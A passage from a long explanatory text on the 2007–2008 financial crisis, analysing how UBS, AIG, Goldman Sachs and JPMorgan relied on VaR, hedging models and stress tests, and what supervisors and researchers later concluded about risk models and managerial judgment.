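When prices fell in the third quarter of 2007, UBS was comparing its trading losses with a VaR figure that barely included these tranches. This is a likely reason for the 16 exceptions reported in *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. The bank removed US mortgage positions from its VaR in early 2008. Its first-quarter report, quoted in *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, called VaR "neither an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions" nor a suitable tool for controlling them.

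### Hedges that covered the first 2 to 4 percent

UBS hedged many of the tranches through what it called Amplified Mortgage Portfolio (AMPS) trades, buying protection on only a small part of each position, typically 2 to 4 percent. According to passages of the shareholder report quoted by Salmon, a statistical analysis of past price movements had indicated that this would protect UBS from any loss, and the desk considered the positions fully hedged. The table shows how this hedge works for a $1 billion position. The last row uses a fall of 43 percent, the ratio of UBS's $21.7 billion write-down to its $50 billion holding.

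| Fall in the position's value | Total loss | Loss left for UBS with 2% protection | With 4% protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | $40 million | $20 million | 0 |
| 10% | $100 million | $80 million | $60 million |
| 43% | $430 million | $410 million | $390 million |

Senior managers received net figures for subprime positions, which left out hedged positions. This is reasonable when a hedge covers the whole possible loss, but UBS also subtracted AMPS positions in full, so a $1 billion tranche with $20 million of protection would appear as zero. The shareholder report attributed about 63 percent of the super-senior losses up to the end of 2007, or nearly $6 billion, to AMPS trades. A statistical estimate had been wrong, and managers who might have questioned it couldn't see the size of the position because of the reporting rule.

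For other tranches, UBS bought protection from monoline insurers, companies that specialise in guaranteeing bonds. UBS judged the insurers' creditworthiness mainly by its own internal ratings. An insurer is more likely to default when the CDOs it has insured are losing value, which is when the bank needs it to pay. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission criticised UBS for ignoring this "wrong way" risk. Some super-senior tranches had no direct hedge yet, but their low VaR was enough to keep them out of the risk reports.

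No report gave senior managers a concise view of the bank's total subprime position. In August 2007 UBS had 173.8 billion francs of exposure to the US mortgage market that would lose value if prices fell, and 66.1 billion francs of positions that would gain value.

### No ceiling on the amount

A limit on face value could have stopped the position from growing even if every risk estimate was wrong, because it requires no assumption about volatility, correlation or the quality of a rating. With a $10 billion limit, a 43 percent write-down would have cost $4.3 billion. Most of the business lines had no such limit. According to the shareholder report, quoted in Fortune's *How UBS came undone*, there were also "no aggregate notional limits" on the CDO warehouse pipeline, the stock of securities waiting to be packaged into CDOs.

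The way UBS approved deals made a ceiling less likely. Its controllers reviewed AMPS trades one at a time, and only after the desk had bought or kept the tranches. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought the volume of these trades justified the fuller review that UBS used for new lines of business, which might have led to a limit on the total. Staff were preparing such a review in mid-2007 but dropped it when the market collapsed.

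The size of the holdings also affected whether UBS could sell them. The CDO desk was convinced it could sell the whole $50 billion at short notice, or buy more hedges. The desk that managed the bank's cash reserves similarly expected to be able to sell its portfolio of AAA and AA asset-backed securities within a month at an acceptable price. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* put that portfolio at $25 billion to $30 billion. Varma's *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds* quotes the shareholder report, which traces the portfolio to 2002, when the bank's credit controllers downgraded Japan and the desk had to find something else to hold. UBS eventually wrote down $1.99 billion on its liquidity reserves.

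### Stress tests and the scenarios UBS rejected

Stress tests should have revealed the problem, since a bank can calculate its losses from a large price fall without estimating how likely the fall is. UBS's Group Executive Board used them as its main tool for managing risk. But the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the scenarios were too optimistic and that the bank's governing bodies had not challenged them enough. The bank had based the shocks on historical statistics, and staff had discarded more aggressive parameters as unrealistic.

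The severity of the stress scenario mattered a great deal because of the AMPS hedges. If a position is protected against the first 4 percent of losses, a stress test with a 3 percent price fall shows no loss. A 10 percent fall would leave a loss of 6 percent, or $3 billion on $50 billion of tranches hedged this way. UBS lost far more than that, but a $3 billion loss might have been enough to make the board ask how large the position was.

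The regulator did not publish the rejected parameters, so it is uncertain whether a test using them would have shown a loss this large, but it said they might have captured the disruption that followed. People overruled this more cautious calculation because it didn't fit their experience. The regulator also said that no one could have foreseen the practical effects of the crisis or its speed. That is only a partial excuse, because a stress test only requires someone to think a scenario plausible enough to calculate the loss it would cause.

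### What the bank's analysts and auditors wrote

UBS's fixed-income research group, which was separate from the trading desks, knew a good deal about subprime loans. It covered the market in three periodicals, Mortgage Strategist, CDO Insight and CDO Performance Reports, and gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, a reader could have concluded from these publications that the outlook for the subprime market was worsening.

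From early 2007, analysts also paid close attention to whether models could value subprime securities properly, or whether the ABX indexes, which track the cost of protection on subprime bonds, gave a truer price. UBS continued to value its super-senior tranches with a model. In November 2007, Moody's said this could produce smaller markdowns than at banks that used the indexes, according to *UBS startles market with $14 billion writedown*.

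However, the analysts did not warn about AAA securities because they did not expect worsening conditions to affect them. This was reasonable for most AAA tranches of RMBS, but not for the AAA tranches of CDOs built from lower RMBS tranches. So the managers who ignored the research missed evidence that subprime loans were deteriorating, but the research group had not told them that their largest position was unsafe.

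While analysing losses at Dillon Read Capital Management (DRCM), UBS's in-house hedge fund, internal audit told a senior risk committee that AAA tranches of CDOs could lose their protection suddenly. Investigators found no evidence that anyone pursued this point. The committee did order a review, called "Deep Dive", of whether the investment bank had risks like DRCM's, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

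### Growth targets and cheap funding

UBS had publicly committed to making its investment bank a market leader, and the fixed-income business was under pressure to catch up with competitors. At the end of May 2007, its managers were still planning considerable growth in securitization, which they expected to require much higher VaR limits. Some competitors had begun to cut their exposure to US housing as early as the third quarter of 2006.

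The board was nevertheless conservative about risk, and UBS repeatedly refused requests to expand in leveraged finance (lending to companies that already have a lot of debt). Because of heavy losses on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, the bank also preferred tradable securities to loans. A business that had to grow without appearing to take much risk had good reason to buy AAA tranches. This caution may have made the problem worse, because UBS relied on ratings and VaR to judge which assets were safe.

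Cheap internal funding made the trade profitable. UBS lent to all its businesses on the same terms, which were generous by competitors' standards, and did not require the length of a loan to match the time needed to sell the asset it funded. The bank had discussed limits on the size of its balance sheet since 2005, but a risk committee rejected hard limits as late as March 2007.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission said no single factor explained the write-downs. Growth targets and cheap funding explain why the desk wanted a large position, and the risk figures help to explain why nobody stopped it. The figures also influenced funding policy, because UBS believed its risk controls were sensitive enough for it to charge every business the same rate. Follow-up was weak partly because closing DRCM in 2007 and moving its positions back into the investment bank took up much of senior managers'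 time when UBS could still have reduced its exposure.

### Whether the risk controllers knew

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that risk controllers had recognised the danger and deliberately ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn bonuses. The strongest support for this finding is that the people who built the position added more super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007 and considered asking for higher limits, which would be odd if they had expected large losses. Fortune gave a harsher account of the same months, in which the desk "simply ignored its own internal analysis" of the CDO market. Both accounts can be true, since a trader may accept that the market is weakening and still believe that a hedged AAA tranche is safe.

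There is less evidence about what the controllers thought. The shareholder report, as quoted by Lanka Business Online, said the controllers had not sufficiently "challenge[d]" the CDO desk, and that pay gave employees "insufficient incentives" to protect the bank in the long term. The regulator described constant pressure from traders for quick decisions and a tendency to get through checks as fast as possible. Traders took those checks as a sign that the bank was well protected.

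The regulator ruled that UBS had violated the legal requirement of proper business conduct, but took no action against individuals. The regulator's own supervision had also been slow. The control committees of the Swiss parliament reported in GPK (2010) that the regulator first asked UBS about subprime mortgages in March 2007, because it had not known of the bank's exposure. UBS itself misunderstood that exposure at the time, so even an honest answer would have misled the regulator.

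## AIG's model of credit losses and the collateral calls it left out

UBS kept super-senior CDO tranches on its own books. The insurance group AIG took on a similar risk by selling credit default swaps (CDS) on such tranches to other firms. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) explains that selling a swap has the same economic effect as borrowing money to buy the insured bond. AIG used a model to estimate the chance of having to pay for defaults, but the model did not cover the cash collateral that AIG's contracts required it to post when the tranches fell in price.

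### What AIG Financial Products sold

AIG sold the swaps through AIG Financial Products (AIGFP), a subsidiary with large operations in London, and guaranteed the subsidiary's obligations. AIG had a AAA rating until 2005, so banks expected it to be able to pay even in a disaster. According to *The CDO Machine*, Gene Park, a managing director at AIGFP, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) that AIGFP tried to make each deal "virtually riskless, and get paid a small premium".

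At the end of 2007, AIG's swaps covered $527 billion of debt. Banks, mostly European, had bought $379 billion of this protection to lower their capital requirements. This portion covered corporate loans and prime mortgages, and AIG lost little on it. Swaps on $78 billion of multisector CDOs, also called ABS CDOs, accounted for 98 percent of the $11.5 billion accounting loss that AIG reported on its swaps for 2007.

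An insurance company has to set aside a reserve when it sells a policy, but regulators didn't treat swaps as insurance, so AIGFP didn't need one. The swaps didn't appear directly on AIG's balance sheet. McDonald and Paulson calculate that counting them as assets raises AIG's ratio of assets to equity at the end of 2007 from 11 to 16.

### Choosing the attachment point

Gary Gorton, a finance professor who consulted for AIGFP, designed its model of CDO losses. Joseph Cassano, who ran AIGFP from 2002 until early 2008, described how deals were approved in *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010). A credit officer first reviewed the proposed deal. Gorton and the unit's analysts then used a "sophisticated actuarial model" to choose the attachment point, the level of losses at which AIG would have to start paying. A risk committee at the parent company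 reviewed nearly every deal before AIGFP could sign it.

If the attachment point was 30 percent, AIG would pay nothing unless the CDO lost more than 30 percent of its assets. Gorton used historical data and worst-case scenarios to estimate how many of the underlying securities might default. According to AIG's investor slides (2008), AIGFP used the model to find the lowest attachment point at which it expected no loss, then negotiated a higher one as an extra cushion.

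The 2014 working-paper version of McDonald and Paulson's *AIG in Hindsight* gives the standard more exactly, citing a 2007 PricewaterhouseCoopers document. AIG was to have no modelled losses, with 99.85 percent confidence, in a scenario centred on the worst recession since the Second World War. That leaves about one chance in 670 of AIG having to pay anything in that scenario. In its results for the third quarter of 2007, AIG (2007) told investors that it had written all its super-senior deals to a "zero loss standard".

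This confidence level was only as reliable as the assumed distribution of losses. As the earlier example of a two-stage mortgage deal showed, slightly underestimating losses on the home loans means greatly underestimating losses on a CDO's senior tranche. AIGFP said its assumptions were more cautious than those of the rating agencies, but they were still based on a history that contained no nationwide fall in house prices on the scale of the one that followed.

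AIGFP's managers recognised part of this problem. The unit's head trader became worried about subprime lending in mid-2005, and at the end of the year the unit decided to stop insuring CDOs with subprime exposure. Gorton later told investors that it did so partly because it was concerned that the model could not handle declining lending standards. He told the FCIC he found it "kind of odd" that other firms carried on.

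AIGFP still trusted its model for the swaps it had already sold. Cassano testified that AIGFP considered hedging these swaps but decided that the older loans behind them were sound. But the managers of some insured CDOs could replace old mortgages with new ones, including loans from 2006 and 2007. AIGFP also completed the deals already in progress, so its exposure kept growing for a time.

### Cash owed before any default

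Collateral is cash or securities that one party to a contract gives the other as protection against a future loss. Insurance regulations barred the monoline insurers, AIG's main competitors, from paying anything until an actual loss occurred. But AIGFP agreed to post collateral if an insured tranche fell in market value. Many of its contracts also entitled the buyer to more collateral if a rating agency downgraded AIG or the tranche.

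Collateral terms varied by buyer. While AIG was rated in the AA category, Goldman Sachs could call for collateral once a tranche had lost more than 4 percent of its value. Société Générale's threshold was 8 percent. Both thresholds fell if AIG's rating did. The Royal Bank of Scotland could call for collateral after any loss in value, while some other contracts did not provide for collateral.

The table shows roughly how much cash AIG would have needed if all $78 billion of its multisector swaps had carried a 4 percent threshold and AIG had to post collateral for any fall in market value beyond it. The last column assumes no threshold, since a downgrade might have removed it. AIG's payments for defaults are zero in every row.

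| Fall in market value of the insured tranches | Collateral with a 4% threshold | Collateral with no threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | $3.1 billion |
| 10% | $4.7 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 25% | $16.4 billion | $19.5 billion |
| 45% | $32.0 billion | $35.1 billion |

Estimating collateral calls does not require a model of mortgage defaults. AIG knew that Gorton's models did not estimate these calls, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in the blog post *AIG killed by CDS collateral calls* (2008). The Journal reported that AIG did not apply effective models of collateral risk, or of the swaps' market value, until the second half of 2007, long after it had sold the swaps. In *How AIG Failed*, Salmon concluded from the same article that AIG had only ever asked Gorton to consider defaults.

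Even a far more elaborate model of defaults would have left out the collateral calls, though Newser's *Geek Squad's Models Missed Risks and AIG Paid Price* judged Gorton's models too simple and quoted him telling investors that they were "all extremely simple". AIGFP's other checks probably left out the calls too. Cassano testified that the unit ran stress tests every quarter, but it used its own model to test whether each deal still met AIG's standards.

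In 2005, a 25 percent fall in the price of a super-senior tranche would have seemed absurd to most bankers. AIG's chief risk officer, Robert Lewis, later said that what happened was "so extreme that it was beyond anything we had planned for" (Insurance Journal, *Financial Crisis Panel Hears from AIG's Cassano, Goldman's Lewis*, 2010). That excuse is weaker for the collateral clauses tied to AIG's own credit rating, because the agencies downgraded AIG twice in 2005 and AIG made more than half of its CDS sales after those downgrades.

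### From the first call to the rescue

On 27 July 2007 Goldman Sachs sent AIG an invoice for $1.8 billion in collateral. That summer Andrew Forster, an AIGFP executive, told a colleague that he expected enormous downgrades of the securities the unit had insured, and that it would have to mark down its books. Yet in August Cassano told investors that he could not reasonably imagine "losing one dollar in any of those transactions", a remark that opens Morgenson's (2008) *Behind Insurer's Crisis, Blind Eye to a Web of Risk*. He later said he had meant losses from defaults, not accounting losses. In that sense his statement was consistent with Forster's, but investors could not tell from it how much cash AIG might need for collateral.

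The tranches hardly traded, so AIG and its counterparties disagreed about what they were worth. Cassano said his team obtained steep reductions from all the counterparties that made the largest calls. In September 2007, AIGFP chose the binomial expansion technique and adapted it to produce its own valuations. Moody's had replaced that method for rating ABS CDOs two years earlier.

On 5 December 2007 Cassano told investors that the swaps had an estimated accounting loss of $1.5 billion. An FCIC summary, *The 12/5/07 Representation that there was a $1.5 billion Estimated Unrealized Valuation* (2010), describes two adjustments in one of the calculations behind this figure. One subtracted $3.6 billion for the difference in value between a swap and the bond it insures, and the other subtracted $732 million for protective features of the CDOs. Without these adjustments, the loss would have been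 about $5.8 billion. In February 2008 AIG's auditors rejected the larger adjustment for lack of evidence, and Cassano left soon afterwards.

The collateral calls kept growing. The figures below, which McDonald and Paulson take from an FCIC timeline, cover all the counterparties that had bought multisector swaps.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
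| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

On 15 September, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG. Total collateral demands were $8.6 billion higher than on the previous Friday. Société Générale accounted for about $5.5 billion of the increase. Removing an 8 percent threshold on the $18.6 billion of debt the bank had insured with AIG would explain only $1.5 billion of that, so other contract terms or lower valuations must have mattered more.

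AIG was losing other sources of cash at the same time. According to the FCIC, money market funds and other investors stopped buying its commercial paper (short-term unsecured debt), and lenders holding mortgage securities as collateral were becoming nervous. AIG lost more cash through its life insurance companies, which lent out their bonds for cash. AIG had put about two thirds of this cash into securities sensitive to house prices and mortgage defaults, and it bought them faster after 2005, just as AIGFP was deciding to stop adding to its own mortgage risk.

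When borrowers returned the bonds, AIG had to give back their cash, but it could not sell the mortgage securities at acceptable prices. It paid out $5.2 billion on 15 September alone. Borrowers demanded $24 billion between 12 and 30 September, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), cited by McDonald and Paulson. AIG lost about $21 billion on this business in 2008. Modelling the collateral on its swaps would therefore have revealed only part of the danger. To see the rest, the parent company would have had to add up every demand for cash that a fall in mortgage prices could trigger.

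The Federal Reserve Bank of New York rescued AIG on 16 September with an initial loan commitment of $85 billion. Government assistance available to the company eventually reached $182.3 billion.

### What the insured securities eventually lost

Collateral calls continued after the rescue, and AIG posted another $17.7 billion. In November and December 2008, Maiden Lane III, a company created by the New York Fed, bought most of the insured CDOs from AIG's counterparties, which then cancelled the swaps. Maiden Lane III paid $29.3 billion, or 47 percent of face value, using a $24.3 billion loan from the New York Fed and $5 billion from AIG. The counterparties also kept the collateral AIG had already posted.

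Cassano told the FCIC in 2010 that there would have been "few, if any, realized losses" on the swaps if AIG had kept them. The CDOs' later performance gives this claim some support. They paid Maiden Lane III $17.1 billion in interest and principal while it held them, and it sold what remained for $22.6 billion, mostly in 2012. The total return was 35 percent, so the late 2008 prices were probably too low given what the securities would pay.

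However, the buyer who earned that return had paid 47 cents on the dollar. AIG had insured the CDOs at full value and had already taken more than $30 billion in markdowns on them, as an analyst pointed out in PropertyCasualty360's *Fed Sells Remaining Maiden Lane III Securities* (2012). The recovery also came after governments and central banks had supported the economy, so it is an uncertain guide to what would have happened without that support.

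McDonald and Paulson tested the claim more directly by estimating how much principal the insured tranches had lost. When Maiden Lane III bought the tranches, the estimated write-downs were zero. By October 2014 they had reached $9.9 billion, or 12 percent of the original face value, and affected 59 percent of the securities. More than a third of the principal was still outstanding, so further losses were possible. These figures include the parts of each tranche that Maiden Lane III did not own.

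Gorton's model therefore failed by its own standard, since AIGFP had set the attachment points so that losses would be extremely unlikely even in a severe recession. But the error in dollars was much smaller than the market losses. Losing $10 billion over six years would have hurt AIG, which had $96 billion of equity at the end of 2007, but would probably not have destroyed it. By 16 September 2008 AIG's counterparties had demanded more than $30 billion in cash, before the insured tranches had suffered any measurable loss of principal.

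A perfect forecast of defaults would not have prevented AIG from running out of cash, because its swap contracts could require it to post collateral when the tranches fell in price, even if they were still paying in full. The model was useful for deciding how much of a CDO's losses other investors should bear before AIG did. AIG's mistake was to treat the model's output as an estimate of how much the swaps could cost the company.

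## Banks that tempered their models with judgment

UBS and AIG used risk models much like those of other large firms, yet some of those firms lost far less. To learn why, seven supervisory agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States sent a questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms in the autumn of 2007 and interviewed their senior managers that November. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) presents their conclusions without naming the firms.

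### What the better firms did

Managers at nearly all the firms were discussing the worsening mortgage market by the first half of 2007. At some, the concern had reached the chief executive by the summer of 2006, which left up to a year to sell or hedge before hedging became too expensive in the second quarter of 2007. Some of the firms that acted early had noticed rising defaults in their own consumer lending and shrank their CDO business in response. At other firms, managers in one division knew that lending standards were slipping while another division kept buying the resulting assets.

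The better firms also valued complex securities themselves, examining the underlying loans instead of simply accepting the credit rating. The few firms that had valuation models for super-senior tranches before the third quarter of 2007 generally avoided large unexpected write-downs, because the models gave them an early reason to sell or hedge. In this respect the better firms used more modelling than the others. When trading dried up, some of them made their traders sell part of a holding to find out what it would fetch. The weaker firms kept valuing their tranches at or near face value, which also lowered their VaR because VaR depends on how much prices move.

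Most of the firms that avoided large surprises compared several measures of risk, including VaR, scenarios, daily profit and loss, and the nominal size of each position, which the supervisors called "devoid of assumptions". Several firms had assigned zero net risk to trades in which they bought a bond and a credit default swap on it. If a firm held $5 billion of such bonds and they fell by 6 percent, or $300 million, while the swaps gained only $200 million, it would lose $100 million on a position that its risk report showed as having no net risk.

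Firms also differed in how quickly they could change a model's assumptions. When they recalculated VaR with data from the turmoil, the figure rose by 30 to 80 percent for most firms, with increases ranging from 10 percent to at least 200 percent. But more recent data did not always give a higher figure. One firm found that the latest prices for one type of risk were less volatile than older ones, and concluded that choosing the period required judgment.

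Stress tests helped only if they added new information and managers were willing to act on them. Several firms that lost money had based their stress tests on the same historical data as their VaR, so they learned nothing more from the tests. At the less successful firms, risk managers struggled to interest senior managers in scenarios with large price falls. Some told the supervisors that the bigger the shock, the less plausible senior managers found it. Staff at UBS had likewise rejected severe scenarios as unrealistic.

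### What eleven interviews can establish

The supervisors acknowledged that their study covered a small number of firms, relied mainly on discussions with them, and ended before the crisis did. They also knew which firms had lost money when they judged how well each one was run. Managers may describe an argument among colleagues as healthy debate if their firm is profitable, but as confusion if it has large losses.

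Chance could also explain some of the differences. If five of the eleven firms did well and six followed a practice that had no effect, at least four of the five successful firms would still have followed it about 18 percent of the time. Among twenty unrelated practices like this, three or four would show such a coincidence on average. The supervisors did not publish a count for each practice, so readers cannot check how strong the patterns were.

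Some of the findings are more convincing because they have a clear explanation. For example, a firm that values a tranche at face value cannot learn from its daily results that the tranche is losing value. It is harder to tell whether "robust dialogue" among senior managers prevented losses. The supervisors noted that results varied even among firms whose leaders had understood and accepted the risks.

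The Senior Supervisors Group, which Canadian and Japanese supervisors had by then joined, published *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* in October 2009. The report kept the earlier list of good practices but gave much more attention to funding. Many firms had financed hard-to-sell assets with loans they had to renew every few days or even overnight. Most large institutions had by then needed some form of official help, so a bank that had handled its mortgage securities well in 2007 might still have been in trouble a year later. The supervisors also blamed pay that rewarded revenue regardless of risk, computer systems that could not add up exposures, and the low standing of risk managers compared with the people who brought in the money.

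For the second study, twenty firms rated themselves against recommendations from supervisors and the industry. All twenty claimed to comply fully on internal coordination and communication, one of the qualities that had supposedly separated good firms from bad ones. Only seven claimed full compliance on identifying concentrations of risk, and seven on the range of scenarios in their stress tests. The supervisors thought the ratings too favourable overall, though they did not verify the answers. Firms' own accounts of their internal communication therefore seem unreliable, and the 2008 study had depended partly on such accounts.

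### Goldman Sachs in December 2006

Goldman Sachs is the best-documented case of a bank whose managers acted before the crisis. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, its mortgage department had a net long position of about $6 billion in December 2006, so it would lose money if mortgage securities fell in price. The department's VaR gave little cause for alarm. It averaged $12 million to $13 million a day at the 95 percent level, according to *Interview of Craig Broderick, Chief Risk Officer* (Hinkley, 2010), a record made for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. A 10 percent fall in the value of the $6 billion position would have cost $600 million, almost fifty times the average daily VaR.

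That month the mortgage traders reported losses on ten consecutive days. David Viniar, the chief financial officer, read the daily profit and loss figures and called a meeting, which Truthout dates to 14 December. The day before, Dan Sparks, the head of the mortgage department, had told the firm's risk committee that two more subprime lenders had failed. Viniar said in *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations* that those at the meeting reached no firm view of where the market was going, but agreed that prices had become more volatile and that the firm should reduce its exposure. The day after the meeting, Sparks told his staff to cut their inventory of risky loans and close out losing bets on house prices.

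Ten losing days in a row could have been chance. If gains and losses were equally likely and each day were independent, a single trading desk would have such a run in about one year out of nine, and a firm with a dozen desks would see one in about three years out of four. But the managers could act without proof that house prices would fall, because they only had to decide whether a low-margin business was worth the risk. Broderick recalled them concluding that it was not. A backtest might have missed the problem, because ten daily losses of $5 million would each have been within the department's VaR while adding up to $50 million.

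The daily losses were informative because Goldman marked its holdings to current market prices. Senate investigators found that the mortgage department was already mostly pessimistic about subprime loans by the middle of 2006, but that opinion alone was not enough to make the firm give up its $6 billion long position, which it still had in December.

Models continued to influence Goldman's decisions. By February 2007 it had moved from a long to a net short position, which peaked at about $10 billion. Later that year a profitable short position began to add heavily to the firm's VaR, and Varma observed in *Levin-Coburn Report and Goldman Risk Management* that Goldman had to unwind it to bring VaR down. A VaR limit thus restrained a bet while it was making money, when traders are least inclined to give it up. Broderick likewise recalled that managers had told traders to get back close to zero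 when the firm became shorter than they wanted.

By August 2007 Goldman's managers could not be certain whether the firm was long or short. It was short according to the VaR model, but long according to a scenario in which investors demanded much higher returns for credit risk. The table shows how both could be right, using an invented portfolio that holds $10 billion of AAA securities and has sold short $1 billion of BBB securities.

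| Position | Ordinary bad day | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of AAA securities held | Price falls 0.05%: loss of $5 million | Price falls 10%: loss of $1 billion |
| $1 billion of BBB securities sold short | Price falls 1%: gain of $10 million | Price falls 50%: gain of $500 million |
| Whole portfolio | Gain of $5 million | Loss of $500 million |

A VaR model based on recent prices reflects the middle column. In a crisis, the hedge covers only half the loss because the AAA holding is so much larger. A firm that used only one of the two measures would not have known there was a discrepancy to investigate.

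Goldman had also applied a simple size limit to its dealings with AIG. From 2005 it hedged part of what AIG might owe it. Broderick said Goldman did this because the amount was so large, not because it doubted AIG. For years the hedges cost money and seemed to bring no benefit.

Other parts of Broderick's account are less consistent with the supervisors' description. His credit staff relied mostly on ratings to assess traded securities, and he could not recall the firm concluding that ratings of mortgage products were too generous. Goldman still had a lot of risk in loans to heavily indebted companies at the end of 2007. In 2008 its mortgage portfolio tended to be long again and lost money. These facts support Viniar's statement that the firm's survival had "nothing to do with prescience".

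### Who bought what Goldman sold

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gave a less flattering account of Goldman in *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), accusing it of recommending four CDOs to clients without fully disclosing its own interests. One of them, Hudson, passed about $1.2 billion of Goldman's long mortgage risk to investors. Goldman told the buyers that its interests were "aligned" with theirs, although it held the entire short side of the deal and so gained whatever they lost. It also said the assets were "sourced from the Street", when it had chosen and priced them itself.

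Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, referred the findings to the Justice Department and the SEC. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate panel concludes Goldman Sachs profited from financial crisis* reported that Goldman disputed many of the findings. In August 2012, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute.

Investigators and Goldman also disagreed about whether the bank had been reducing its risk or betting on a collapse. The investigators pointed to billions of dollars in gross revenue from two large short positions, the second of which Viniar had called "the big short". Goldman replied, according to Fortune (2011), that it had taken on the shorts partly to get out of earlier bets on rising house prices, and that its mortgage unit's poor results proved this. Viniar put the firm's net revenue from residential mortgage products at less than $500 million in 2007, about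 1 percent of its total, and below zero for 2007 and 2008 combined. Large losses on the firm's other mortgage holdings can explain why its large gains on the shorts left so little net revenue. But a net short position of $10 billion is far from neutral, even if managers later told traders to reduce it.

Goldman's sales passed risk to other investors, which limits the case for judgment. Its managers could act on a modest suspicion because those investors still trusted the ratings and would buy. If all eleven firms in the supervisors' study had tried to sell in December 2006, they would have driven prices down and many could not have sold their holdings. Hedging had a similar limit. The Senior Supervisors Group found that hedges were less effective because many firms had bought protection through the same few credit indices.

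### JPMorgan and the business it declined

JPMorgan helped invent synthetic CDOs but stayed out of most of the subprime CDO business, a decision the Financial Times journalist Gillian Tett described in *Fool's Gold* (2009). The bank's derivatives team tried mortgages early on but largely gave them up because it had no data on how home loans across the country would default in a housing slump. During the boom, senior managers looked again at what their competitors were doing and could not see how the thin income from super-senior tranches made up for the risk.

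Information from JPMorgan's mortgage-servicing arm, which collects borrowers' payments, also helped the bank. Shawn Tully reported in Fortune in 2008 that the arm had seen late payments on subprime loans rise sharply. In October 2006 the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told the head of securitized products to start selling subprime loans, and the bank sold more than $12 billion of them. The supervisors praised this kind of communication between divisions.

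Both accounts appeared after other banks had reported large mortgage losses, and both drew heavily on people who worked at JPMorgan, so they may make its decisions look more deliberate than they were. The bank was also not always cautious. In 2011 it paid $153.6 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled buyers of a mortgage CDO in 2007 by not telling them that a hedge fund betting against the deal had helped choose its assets. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. JPMorgan's losses on credit derivatives in 2012 also suggest that a firm's good judgment may not last.

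### Evidence from more banks

Anette Mikes, an accounting scholar, began studying bank risk departments well before the crisis, so hindsight is less of a problem in her work. Her *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (2011) draws on detailed studies of two banks and 53 interviews at five others between 2001 and 2010. She found two cultures among them. "Quantitative enthusiasts" tried to measure as many risks as possible and trusted the results enough to use them in allocating capital and judging performance. "Quantitative sceptics" used models as a rough guide and spent more time discussing scenarios and emerging problems with senior managers.

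Her fieldwork shows that banks under similar regulation could choose how much to trust their models. It can't show which culture lost less money, because seven banks are too few and she did not design the study to compare losses. A sceptical approach is also harder to evaluate, because staff can check a VaR figure against later losses but will find it much harder to judge whether a conversation about emerging risks was any good. It also depends on executives being willing to listen.

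Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested whether banks fared better when their risk managers had more standing. In the 2010 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, they built a risk management index for the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid officers and was well paid relative to the chief executive. The index also measured how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher in 2006 had smaller holdings of privately issued mortgage securities, and their profits and share prices generally held up better in 2007 and 2008.

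The version published in 2013 extends the comparison to 1995–2010. Banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next, measured by the average fall in their share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days. This evidence is better than the supervisors' interviews because the scores come from facts that banks disclosed at the time rather than managers' later descriptions of themselves.

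However, owners who dislike risk may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid subprime mortgages. If so, giving a risk officer at a more aggressive bank the same title and salary might change very little. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself in different years, which removes any constant difference in temperament. This doesn't rule out the possibility that a bank's owners became more cautious and then changed both its risk officer and its investments. The index measures how much authority a risk officer has, and a powerful officer may still firmly believe in models. The results therefore support giving risk managers influence more than they support overruling a model's figures.

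*This Time Is the Same* (2012), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz, raises the possibility that the causes lay deeper than risk management. They compared how the shares of 347 US banks performed in 2007 and 2008 with how they had performed in the crisis of 1998, when Russia defaulted and Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed. The banks hit hardest in 1998 did worse than the others in the later crisis, though they should have done better if bad experiences taught banks to be careful. For each percentage point of value that a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost about two thirds of a point more per year in the later crisis.

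A bank's performance in the first crisis predicted its performance in the second about as strongly as its leverage on the eve of the second did. Having the same chief executive in both crises did not explain this pattern. The banks that did badly twice tended to have grown faster, borrowed more and relied more on short-term funding. Luck is unlikely to explain why results across the group repeated after nine years, although it could still account for an individual bank such as Goldman. Broderick traced Goldman's caution to heavy trading losses in 1994, after which the partners built a proper risk department. If he was right, Goldman learned from its losses, unlike most of the badly hit banks in the study.

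Most of the 347 banks had little trading business, so the study is better evidence about lending and borrowing than about VaR, but its findings agree with the supervisors' later emphasis on funding. A bank that relies heavily on short-term borrowing can fail even if its managers question every model, because its lenders may stop lending before the managers can act.

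## What practitioners and regulators concluded about models and judgment

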